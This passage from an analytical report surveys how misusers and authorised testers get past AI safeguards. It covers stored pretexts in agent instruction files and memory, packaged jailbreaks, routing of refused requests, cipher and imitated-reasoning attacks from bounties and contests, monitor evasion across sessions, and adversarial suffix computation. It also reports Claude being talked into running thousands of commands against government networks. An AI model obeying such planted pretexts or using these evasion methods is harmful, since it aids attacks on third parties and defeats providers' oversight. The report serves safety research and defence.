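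Google thinks the HONESTCUE malware is designed to hide from security products, which can't find code that Gemini hasn't written yet, so avoiding a refusal may not have been the main aim. Google attributes the malware to one person or a small group with modest skills, and thinks it is probably still a proof of concept.

Hephaestus, an attack toolkit that Cisco Talos found among recovered files, applies decomposition to a whole operation. Its operators defined more than a dozen AI agents with narrow roles, such as scouting or working on cloud systems, and wrote 15 numbered playbooks for separate stages. No agent had the full objective. The toolkit could go from researching a victim to establishing lasting access without human involvement. Its operators ran several campaigns over months and broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

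Talos calls this division of work the core evasion technique. But the operators also wrote the agents' instructions in neutral language, which may partly explain why the models so rarely refused. Talos doesn't name the models, and any uncensored ones would have rarely refused anyway.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases from biology, the field where a single harmful success could matter most. In all five, people got around Anthropic's regional restrictions to use Claude. Anthropic calls them working scientists and doesn't assert that they meant any harm, so the cases are better evidence about the limits of safeguards than about misuse.

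In two of them, the classifiers did recognise work on dangerous viruses, but the work could continue on other models without anyone breaking a classifier. Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military connections. The platform's developers then added a feature that sent such requests to other companies' more permissive models. In the other case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only on Anthropic's weaker models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the subject.

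The classifiers let the remaining work through. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application to study how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, suppress immunity. The application focused explicitly on weakening the viruses, and Anthropic says Claude helped because of that focus and the research's dual use. The same knowledge would also interest someone who wanted to strengthen a virus.

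Two other researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and venoms, largely for stated medical purposes, and mostly without hindrance. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so original research by experts fell outside its scope. One of the researchers told Claude to be vague about which agents were involved in progress reports to a national research programme. That may have hidden the work from people reading the reports, but Anthropic doesn't say it affected the classifier.

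Broader classifiers would catch more of this. Anthropic has put stricter ones on Claude Fable 5, which limit a wide range of biological questions with both good and bad uses. They also make decomposition harder, because many of the pieces fall inside the blocked area. But honest biologists lose the same help.

### Is the help worth worrying about?

One could argue that harmless requests bring little benefit to a misuser, since a person who can divide an attack into parts and reassemble them already has most of the necessary skill and could have got a translation or a debugged script elsewhere. Google's evidence partly supports this. Google says propaganda operations have become more productive, but it had seen no breakthrough capabilities among them or the state hacking groups it tracks. In the bird-flu case, Anthropic judged Claude's help to be "primarily clerical".

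These judgements come from companies assessing their own products, and the bird-flu one applies to models that Anthropic considers weak at expert biology. Clerical help can also matter at scale. Human writers could have done everything the dating-app studio needed, but no studio could cheaply employ enough of them to play 4,700 people. When Anthropic assesses how much an attacker has gained from AI, it looks at speed and scale as well as the depth of the attacker's abilities.

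The argument that misusers could have managed without a hosted model is strongest when they need it for a single skill and weakest when they have split up a hard task well. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that a test can show the benefit of a strong model only if the weak model can't do the task alone. In some of the pairings that Jones and colleagues tried, for example, Mixtral did nearly as well without Opus. Reports of real misuse rarely include such a comparison, so it is unclear how many of these misusers would have failed without a hosted model.

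### What monitoring across requests can and can't do

A provider that looks at a user's requests together can catch some of what a classifier misses. The same 2025 benchmark gives the example of someone seeking a remote job under a false identity. Honest applicants also ask for help with job-hunting, so the provider has to reason over many separate conversations to recognise the deception.

Giving a monitor more text to read may not be enough. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over a series of proposed code changes. Monitors that simply saw more of the history missed it, and only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. A person who spreads work over many sessions poses much the same problem.

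False alarms limit what any monitor can do, so the benchmark scores monitors by how many culprits they catch at a fixed rate of false alarms. Suppose a million people ask about fruit cakes and 100 of them want the forbidden recipe, though real misusers may be rarer than that. A monitor that catches 90% of the culprits and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 culprits and 9,999 innocent people. The provider can't ban them all, and checking them by hand would take a lot of work.

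The provider also has to know which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that earlier successes in detecting decomposition came from monitors that could see the whole history over which the attacker pooled the answers. The paper removes that advantage by spreading the requests over identities that the provider can't link. It keeps the visible requests the same and changes only whether one group pools the answers or several unrelated people ask. A monitor that sees only those requests can't tell the two cases apart.

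The orthopoxvirus case presents the opposite difficulty, because many people used one account. It belonged to a reseller that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anyone who read the account's history as one person's work would be misled. The chikungunya platform also used a service under which the provider keeps no record of the content, so nobody can review the exchanges afterward.

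Monitoring works better when investigators have a place to start. The blocked chikungunya application led Anthropic to look at the platform behind it, although Anthropic's classifier had already stopped every related exchange. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the network that disguised their location, but the operator was back within days. Users also tend to reveal the purpose of long projects, because they have to supply context to get useful help. The toxin researcher who wanted vague progress reports still revealed enough for Anthropic to identify a national research programme.

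Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. For the most capable biological work, it concludes that providers should check who the user is and offer access only through programmes for trusted users, because the content of a request can't show whether the work is legitimate.

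## Do misusers automate or package their jailbreaks?

The misusers in the recovered logs mostly got past refusals by hand. They typed a false claim, and if the model still refused, they reworded the request or opened a new session. Someone who runs many sessions could save work by writing the pretext once and having the agent load it every time, sending refused requests to a different model, or running a program that searches for a prompt that works. The evidence for these methods is very uneven, though security companies tend to discuss them together as a move towards automation. Several misusers have stored their pretexts, but only a few accounts describe software that passes requests between models. None of the misusers described so far is known to have used a search program on a hosted model.

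### Pretexts that load themselves

A coding agent usually starts each session by reading a text file in the project's folder. Developers use this agent instruction file to describe the project, set coding standards and tell the agent how to behave. Some agents also have a memory, a set of notes kept between sessions. A user can put a false claim in either the file or the memory.

In its digest for January and February 2026, Check Point Research describes a packaged jailbreak for Claude Code that people were distributing on criminal forums. Its maker filled the agent's instruction file with a new role and orders that override the safety rules. Check Point Research regards this as a qualitative shift from manipulating a model's replies to abusing the structure of the agent around it. But many of the 2023 ChatGPT jailbreak templates also combined a new role with orders to disregard earlier instructions,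 so the package is probably best understood as a template jailbreak saved where the agent will read it automatically.

There is little evidence that the package works. Screenshots appear to show Claude Code writing a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer, but Check Point Research calls this output "alleged" and doesn't report testing the package. In a shorter blog post, Check Point (2026) states as fact that the agent willingly generates malware, and adds that attackers can alter an agent's skill files in the same way. Neither account gives a price, the number of users or the model the package ran on.

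The Russian-speaking fraudster in the Cisco Talos study similarly used an agent's memory, storing a claim to be a security tester whose targets were all approved in advance, along with orders not to refuse on ethical grounds, add warnings or question the user's intentions. Talos considers this more durable than manipulating one prompt at a time, because the claim applies to every later session.

A new session normally starts without a pretext the user typed in an earlier one, and in a very long session the agent may shorten or drop early messages to make room for later ones. A pretext saved in the instruction file is there before the first request of every session, so the model may never produce a refusal that the user has to talk it out of. Putting the pretext in that file may also help because, according to Check Point Research, Claude Code treats the file as authoritative.

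Storing a claim doesn't make it more believable, though. The model's trained refusals still apply, and any classifier still screens the requests and replies. A shared file also sends the provider the same text each time someone uses it. The provider can copy the file from the forum and learn to recognise it, as OpenAI seems to have done with popular templates in November 2023.

In another Talos case, a stored persona failed. The Spanish-speaking hacker wrote a set of files that gave an agent a name, a memory, a working method and the identity of a criminal hacker. When the hacker asked it to find flaws in a small app that ran inside Telegram, the model objected. The hacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model. The persona may have failed where the fraudster's notes worked because it was openly criminal, while the notes gave an innocent explanation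 for the work. Talos doesn't report how either model behaved without the stored text, so it is unclear how much storing the text affected the results.

Many stored files that help attackers have nothing to do with refusals:

- The French-speaking credential thief's instruction file told the agent to be as thorough as possible. A separate file approved 121 kinds of command in advance, so that the agent could run them without asking. This removes a check that protects the user from the agent's mistakes. It does nothing to the model's refusals.
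- Google Threat Intelligence Group saw hackers experimenting with a skill package for Claude Code built from more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports. Its purpose is to make the model better at finding flaws.
- RAPTOR, an open-source set of skill files by established security researchers, makes Claude Code an autonomous tool for finding and exploiting flaws. Check Point Research found people sharing it on a criminal forum, but it is legitimate software.
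- Suspected North Korean hackers changed the settings on victims' own computers so that starting Claude Code downloaded a backdoor, as Hindustan Times reports. The target here was the victim's agent, and nobody had to persuade a model of anything.

Honest testers also write down what they have permission to attack, as the apparently legitimate bug hunter in the Talos study did, so a provider can't treat a stored claim of authorisation as a sign of misuse.

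Misusers can also build a pretext into malware, so that no one has to type it. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that the security company ESET first identified, sends Gemini a description of whatever is on the victim's screen and asks where to tap or swipe. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the program's prompt begins by giving Gemini a harmless persona to get past its safety filters. Google doesn't say whether the persona was needed, and Gemini might well have complied without it, because working out the position of a button is an innocent task. The operators can replace the program's Gemini keys remotely if a provider blocks them. Google has disabled the assets linked to the operators.

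### A jailbreak inside a product

Sellers were packaging jailbreaks in 2023, when several of the "unrestricted" chatbots on underground markets were just hosted models with a prompt attached. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a more recent seller, a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim, who put jailbreaks into a hacking tool. Maor works for Cato Networks, as does Simonovich, who examined the WormGPT successors.

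Trim's first post was a free tutorial on getting Claude Opus to write malware. Maor dates it to 13 March 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* gives 31 March. The post described six methods that a person can carry out by hand. Trim claimed that one of them works 90% of the time, but Maor doesn't report testing it. If Claude still refused, the post suggested trying other companies' models and, finally, an open-weight model that the user could run without restrictions.

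On 21 June Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a platform that scans websites for weaknesses. According to Maor, its AI component builds directly on the methods in the tutorial. Claude Opus 4.8 handles the most serious flaws, the open-weight model GLM-5 writes reports on how to exploit them, and fourteen conventional scanning tools do the rest. Trim offered free access to the first fifty testers and looked for partners to help make money from it. Maor doesn't say how many people used the platform and names no victims.

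Trim said the instructions given to Opus 4.8 were a modified version of a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5. Maor considers the leak enormously significant because attackers who can read the rules can write inputs that work around them. This seems overstated, since a copy of the prompt doesn't disable Fable 5's classifiers, and Trim's tool doesn't run on Fable 5. Developers who use a model through an API normally write their own system prompt, so Trim may just have borrowed some well-written text.

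The platform shows that a customer could benefit from a jailbreak without knowing what it was. The customer enters a web address and gets a report in under ten minutes, according to Maor. The platform's operator has to keep the jailbreak working as Anthropic's safeguards change and replace the API key when Anthropic closes the account. Trim bought a key from a reseller for $4.

### Passing on a refused request

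Bitsight describes jailbreaks as turning into repeatable workflows that combine disguised requests with "model routing, testing, and retry logic". In routing, software chooses which model receives each request. Testing presumably means trying prompts to see which work, perhaps on several models, and retry logic resends a request when it fails. All three are common in commercial software that uses language models, since businesses also want to switch when a model is slow, expensive or unavailable.

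Stevens's summary of the research says more cautiously that users are "experimenting" with these things. Neither publication identifies anyone who has built such a workflow, the models it used or what it obtained. Trim's tutorial includes a fallback that the user carries out by hand. In Trim's product, each model has a fixed job, and Maor doesn't mention the product passing refused requests from one to the other.

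The best-documented example of routing is the life-science platform that began sending requests to more permissive models after Anthropic's classifier blocked its chikungunya application. Its developers didn't need a jailbreak, and nobody has shown that the scientists involved meant harm.

State-linked hackers have some of the tools they would need to do the same. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that UNC5673, a group linked to China, used a relay program to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another Chinese group, UNC6201, tried to use a public script that gets past bot checks, signs up for paid accounts and immediately cancels them. Google reports no case in which the software responded to a refusal by trying another company's model.

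### Software that searches for a working prompt

Even a program that only resends the same prompt could help a misuser, because a model may answer it differently each time. Suppose that a template gets the forbidden plum cake recipe one time in twenty. If the attempts are independent, a program that sends it twenty times has a 64% chance of getting the recipe at least once. Query-only tools like PAIR also rewrite the prompt after each refusal. Bitsight's description would fit either kind of program.

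As far as the investigators have disclosed, no misuser in the threat reports and recovered logs described above ran a published query-only tool against a hosted model. Some may do so without it being reported, since neither a successful user nor the provider has much reason to publicise it. Stevens also says Bitsight's full research covers "jailbreak tooling", which could include such tools.

Still, there are reasons to think that misusers rarely automate their search for jailbreaks. Providers do notice and report other kinds of automated querying. Google Threat Intelligence Group spotted the thousands of repetitive prompts that APT45 sent about software flaws, and iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025* describes the group's findings on attempts to copy Gemini by questioning it in bulk. An automated jailbreak search ought to be easier to spot than either,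 because it produces a long series of forbidden requests and refusals. Lack of means is not a good explanation for the rarity either. Paid testers already run repeated jailbreak tests, some with a second model attacking the first, as Techzine notes, and misusers can buy disposable accounts to replace those that get banned.

The most likely explanation is that misusers have had little need for an automated search. In the OALABS logs, Claude and Codex rarely blocked the attacker, and he usually got past a block by rewording his request. Setting up a search tool would have taken him more time than it saved. Someone facing a model that refuses much more reliably would have a stronger reason to automate, but could also switch to a different model.

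### Attackers mostly automate the attack on the victim

Attackers have been much quicker to automate the hacking itself than their jailbreaks. The security writer Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, relays an account from Gambit Security, the company that found the Aur0ra logs. An unknown user told Claude to act as an elite hacker and find weaknesses in Mexican government networks. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, but the user eventually persuaded it in ordinary Spanish. It then did most of the technical work, executing thousands of commands on the networks.

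The OALABS researchers describe the same division of labour. In passages quoted by TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used vague low-skill prompts in Claude and Codex*, they say the attacker had to supply the right framing, but often gave vague instructions and left Claude to research exposed services, write the exploits and collect the data.

| Operation | How the user dealt with safeguards | What the AI did by itself |
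|---|---|---|
| Mexican government networks | Expert persona; Claude warned, then complied | Executed thousands of commands |
| OALABS attacker | Claimed authorisation; reworded after blocks | Found weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected data |
| Chinese-speaking hacker (Talos) | Claimed to be in a contest | Took more than 4,200 actions in two sessions |
| Portuguese-speaking tester (Talos) | Claimed to own some targets | Ran more than 500 commands |
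| Hephaestus (Talos) | Neutral wording and small tasks, written in advance | Ran attacks from research to lasting access |
| Credential theft reported by Google | Not stated | Helped build and launch the operation in under six hours |

The credential theft in the last row comes from Google's September 2026 tracker. CyberInsider reports that a criminal used several AI agents working together, and that one intrusion combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and instructions written beforehand. CyberInsider doesn't specify whether those instructions contained a pretext. The use of a pretext is also unclear in Google's November edition, which, according to Hindustan Times, describes a program called exploit_agent that analysed and exploited software flaws with no human involved. Its operators aimed it at French websites, mainly in media, entertainment and education.

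According to Axios's summary of the Talos findings, AI helped sophisticated hackers automate the search for unknown flaws, while novices struggled to get beyond building their tools. The denial-of-service operator with the Android televisions was one such novice.

When an attack runs unattended, nobody is there to reword a refused request. Its operators have to deal with refusals beforehand by storing a pretext, wording the tasks neutrally (as the Hephaestus operators did), or choosing a model that won't object. As more attacks run this way, stored instructions will probably become more common, and a provider that recognises one set could interrupt every campaign that uses it.

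## How do skilled testers break guarded models, and do misusers do the same?

Most of the misusers described so far succeeded with a false claim or a second attempt, and few of them faced the strongest classifiers. Authorized testers of better-guarded models also try simple methods, but when they get past a classifier, they have often used ciphers or disguises. Investigators have rarely found these techniques in records of misuse.

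Public contests go back at least to HackAPrompt in 2023, where players tried to make models ignore a developer's instructions. Later contests are more useful for comparing skilled testers with misusers because they involved newer models, some guarded by classifiers.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty for getting past two classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the reply as the model wrote it. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants based on their experience, free time and ethical judgement, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions it answered.

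Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, because making a weapon takes many steps and an untrained person would need reliable help with most of them. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and gave credit if the answer contained at least half as much relevant detail. Anthropic estimates that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours, and they submitted 113 reports. No report earned credit for all ten questions. Nine earned credit for more than six, but no report earned credit for more than five when the grader required as much detail as the unguarded model gave.

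The testers tried role-play, DAN and other templates, encodings, gradual escalation and decomposition, and some used other language models to help write attacks. The two most successful strategies were simpler. Testers reworded a forbidden question until it resembled ordinary science, or got the model to write very long answers, which earned credit through their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the testers had mostly exploited the grader, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. The successful attacks did not include the established universal jailbreaks, which work on models without classifiers even when the request is openly harmful.

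Misusers also reword requests, as GTG-84005 did when it negotiated milder wording with Claude, but they gain nothing from a long answer that only satisfies a grader.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts on several versions of the model. Even a version with no safeguards gave a creditable answer to only about 16% of them, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions so much. Trained refusals reduced this to 14%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. This suggests that the classifiers provide most of the protection against skilled people. The testers wrote these prompts expecting refusals, so the result doesn't show that trained refusals are useless against ordinary users. The prototype was far too strict to sell, however, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

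In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone spend a week trying to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part in more than 300,000 exchanges, spending a total of about 3,700 hours. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four winning jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, because its user had to supply parts of one answer.

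The most successful methods in the demonstration were:

- ciphers and encodings that hid the reply from the output classifier
- role-play, often set up through the system prompt
- harmless words in place of the names of dangerous chemicals
- prompt injection, in which the user's text poses as instructions that the model should obey

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He argued that a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection is fair for most kinds of misuse, because someone with a single question might get an answer. In the bounty, more than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, and only four included an answer to the hardest.

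Anthropic's standard makes more sense for weapons. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a task with many independent steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to ten steps in a row is then 0.6%. A phishing email takes one step, so the same jailbreak would work 60% of the time.

### How much effort the later bounties took

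*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general ways Anthropic's testers had found by January 2026 to get past the older pair of classifiers. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request through a longer harmless text and had the model put it back together. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without seeing the request.

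Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. It then reduced the computation needed by having a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare the three designs by counting high-risk jailbreaks, defined as those that drew answers to more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

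| Safeguard | Testers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries per high-risk jailbreak | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap screening, then a better classifier | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 | None in full detail |

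The last column is stricter for the third design, where answers had to match the unguarded model's detail rather than reach half of it. The testers reported their own hours, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments before the third round. Testers spent another 1,700 hours on a fourth design, which also monitors the model's internal activity, and found no universal jailbreak.

Expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system in the third result, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. The bounty therefore showed only that its participants didn't find one with the time and money on offer.

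An attack can also make the model worse at its task. Two of the methods that worked on the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. A chemist might notice the errors, but a novice would have trouble spotting them.

### Contests against AI agents

The biggest contest so far ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with a prize pool of $171,800. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, held it with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their operators' rules. The agents ran on 22 models and did 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping for a customer. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, including at least one against every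 model in every job.

Many of these attacks were indirect prompt injections, which misusers, in the sense used here, have no need for. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that somebody else's agent will read, so the agent's user is the victim. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. The participants most like misusers asked an agent directly for prohibited content, such as malicious code or a scam, and succeeded in 4.8% of sessions.

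The most common successful methods misled the model about its situation. Some participants wrote text that looked like new instructions from the operator. Others imitated the model's own reasoning, so that it seemed to have already considered and approved the request, or announced that a new session had begun with different facts. A misuser's pretext is a lie about who the user is or what the work is for, while the contest methods misrepresent who wrote the text, which takes more knowledge of how models process a conversation.

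A few attacks were templates that a participant could fill in with any task. One of them worked for 58% of the tasks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

Gray Swan's next large contest of this kind allowed only indirect attacks, and the agent also had to hide the attack from its user for it to count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

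Imitation reasoning was again the most effective method, with a 4.3% success rate, although the organisers had switched off most of the models' own reasoning. Orders to stop thinking about safety and promises of reward or threats of punishment were the next most effective. The most versatile attack presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical versions, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A few people therefore account for much of the variety of attacks in a contest, as a few prolific posters did in the jailbreak communities of 2023.

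Dziemian and colleagues also tried some of the successful attacks on all the other models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Those that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that practising by hand on a weakly guarded open model is poor preparation for attacking the best-guarded hosted ones. The experiment doesn't test surrogate optimisation, because participants typed their attacks into a website and didn't use Qwen's weights to compute them.

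### A catalogue of 28 jailbreaks

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each of 28 jailbreaks damages a model's performance. The jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bounty, expert testers at the British and American government institutes, and academic work. Nineteen use ciphers to hide the request and the reply. The other nine use techniques such as role-play, prompt injection and adversarial suffixes.

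Two thirds of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic studied use ciphers, but that doesn't show how common ciphers are in real jailbreaks. The researchers chose the jailbreaks to cover a wide range of techniques, and most came from experienced testers attacking safeguards that were in use. Many of the testers were trying to get past classifiers for biological weapons, and a cipher is an obvious thing to try against a classifier that reads text. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding in the attackers' logs it recovered, but those attackers mostly had to get past only the model's trained refusals.

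Jailbreaks reduce performance less as models improve. Averaged over the jailbreaks and five sets of biology and science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Stronger models are better at decoding a cipher and still answering the question. Poor answers used to be one reason for misusers not to bother with ciphers, and that reason is getting weaker. But in a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Many of the hackers in the recovered logs used agents, so ciphers would probably have reduced performance more on their tasks than on these question sets.

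Few jailbreaks in the catalogue get past Anthropic's current classifiers without greatly reducing the model's performance. Zhu and colleagues tested them with 25 harmful biology requests. The best was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in which a program repeatedly queries the safeguards to compute text to put before the request. It got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the model's performance by less than 5%. Some complicated ciphers got through more than half the time but reduced performance by about a third, and most of the other jailbreaks almost never got through.

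Fixed templates also do badly in automated tests against the newest Claude models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attacker model tried four families of jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests. Ciphers, role-play and other fixed disguises succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, over roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. The two models differed mainly in how well they resisted persuasion. The campaign got 620 harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 and 1,315 from Claude Opus 4.8, counting only answers that at least four of five other models judged harmful. These answers covered ten categories of harm, and Fable 5's special classifiers protect only certain areas, so many of its 620 were presumably outside those areas.

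Human skill still matters on less well-guarded models. In the FAR.AI tests, Timm and colleagues found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when experts guided the combination of techniques as when techniques were combined at random. The expert-guided jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several fields. Even the experts found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

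### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, but much heavier safeguards. Anthropic, the American government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had already spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. No tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, and planned to rely on monitoring to catch it.

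Soon after the release, the hobbyist Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the safeguards by using several AI agents together. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* lists the alleged methods, including long documents, unusual characters, stories and splitting a task into smaller requests. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of the posted outputs, and that others contained general information that was already public. No public evidence has settled the dispute. Pliny also posted what he said was Fable 5's system prompt. Anthropic doesn't treat such leaks as a security risk, and publishes its system prompts itself.

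A report by researchers at Amazon had much greater consequences. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* gives the account of Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and says she is the only outside expert to have read the report. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with publicly known flaws and asked for a security review, which it refused. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it did, and after some follow-up requests it also wrote test scripts. Moussouris says this is ordinary defensive work and no jailbreak took place.

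The government took the report much more seriously. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* summarises other outlets' reporting on the government's position. Politico reported that Amazon went to senior officials on Thursday 11 June, after its researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks. Officials reportedly spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method, although the basis for this suspicion is unclear. Anthropic disputed the claim and said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

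On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases from leading developers. More than a hundred security experts signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision.

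Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5's classifiers partly support both sides, because they class fixing known flaws as harmless but developing exploits as high-risk. In one case, the Amazon researchers got code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, which is close to what the classifiers were meant to block. However, when Anthropic gave the same task to other models, all of them produced the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, so an attacker would have gained very little from using Fable 5 for this.

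Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, and Anthropic began work with other companies on the framework for rating jailbreaks by severity.

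If Moussouris's account is right, the finding that led to Fable 5 being taken offline came from asking for much the same work in different words, which many misusers would have thought to do.

### Where testers and misusers differ

Contest organisers usually reward broad jailbreaks, and the prizes attract people willing to work for them. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's older classifiers, and 100 hours on the one for the exchange classifier. The attacker in the OALABS logs usually got past a block by rewording his request, so a search that long would have wasted his time.

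Testers can't choose an easy target. Anthropic's bounties gave them one guarded system and the questions Anthropic most wanted it to refuse, and Gray Swan's contests hid the models' names. A misuser can try another provider, pick a model with weaker safeguards, or ask for something the classifiers don't cover. The evidence on misuse therefore comes mostly from hacking, fraud and propaganda on models without the strongest safeguards, while the most careful testing concerns weapons.

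Testers also face few consequences when an attempt fails. Participants had permission to keep trying, and Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the public demonstration. Outside a contest, it could investigate an account that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update them to block a new technique. People with a supply of stolen keys are closer to a tester's position, because they can switch to another key when one is blocked.

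Testers also have a grader to tell them when an answer is good. Anthropic points out that someone who wanted to use the chemistry a model is meant to withhold would have to check it by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult. This is an obstacle to making weapons, but much less of one in hacking, where an attacker can run the code against a target and see within minutes whether it works.

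The comparison is weakest for capable misusers with plenty of time. A state espionage group could spend 100 hours on a jailbreak that would serve a whole campaign, and such groups are the least likely to leave logs on an exposed server. Contests don't represent them well either. Anthropic selected its bounty participants partly for their ethics, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these participants are only a subset of possible adversaries.

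Other people don't automatically learn skilled testers' best techniques. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model they tested, and shared the more dangerous material only with developers and government institutes. Misusers are more likely to get jailbreaks from hobbyists who post them publicly, although the automated tests on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 suggest that familiar kinds of fixed templates and ciphers now rarely work on the best-guarded models.

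## Why are computed attack strings so rarely seen outside the laboratory?

None of the threat reports or recovered logs described so far includes a misuser who attached an adversarial suffix to a request, although researchers have had a reliable way to compute these strings since July 2023 and have published the code.

The strings may work poorly on today's hosted models, or providers may filter them out or quickly patch the models against them. Misusers may lack the skill to compute them, or have easier ways to get what they want. Some misusers may also use them without anyone recording it.

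### What the method needs and what it produces

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method for computing attack strings. A program leaves the user's forbidden request unchanged and adds a string after it. It changes the string piece by piece until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Zou and colleagues found that a model that begins this way usually goes on to give the forbidden answer.

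Suppose the forbidden answer is the plum cake recipe again, and *P* is the probability that an open-weight model opens its reply by agreeing to give it. The program tries to minimize −log *P* (using the natural logarithm), which is called the loss. If the model nearly always refuses and *P* is 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. If *P* rises to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7.

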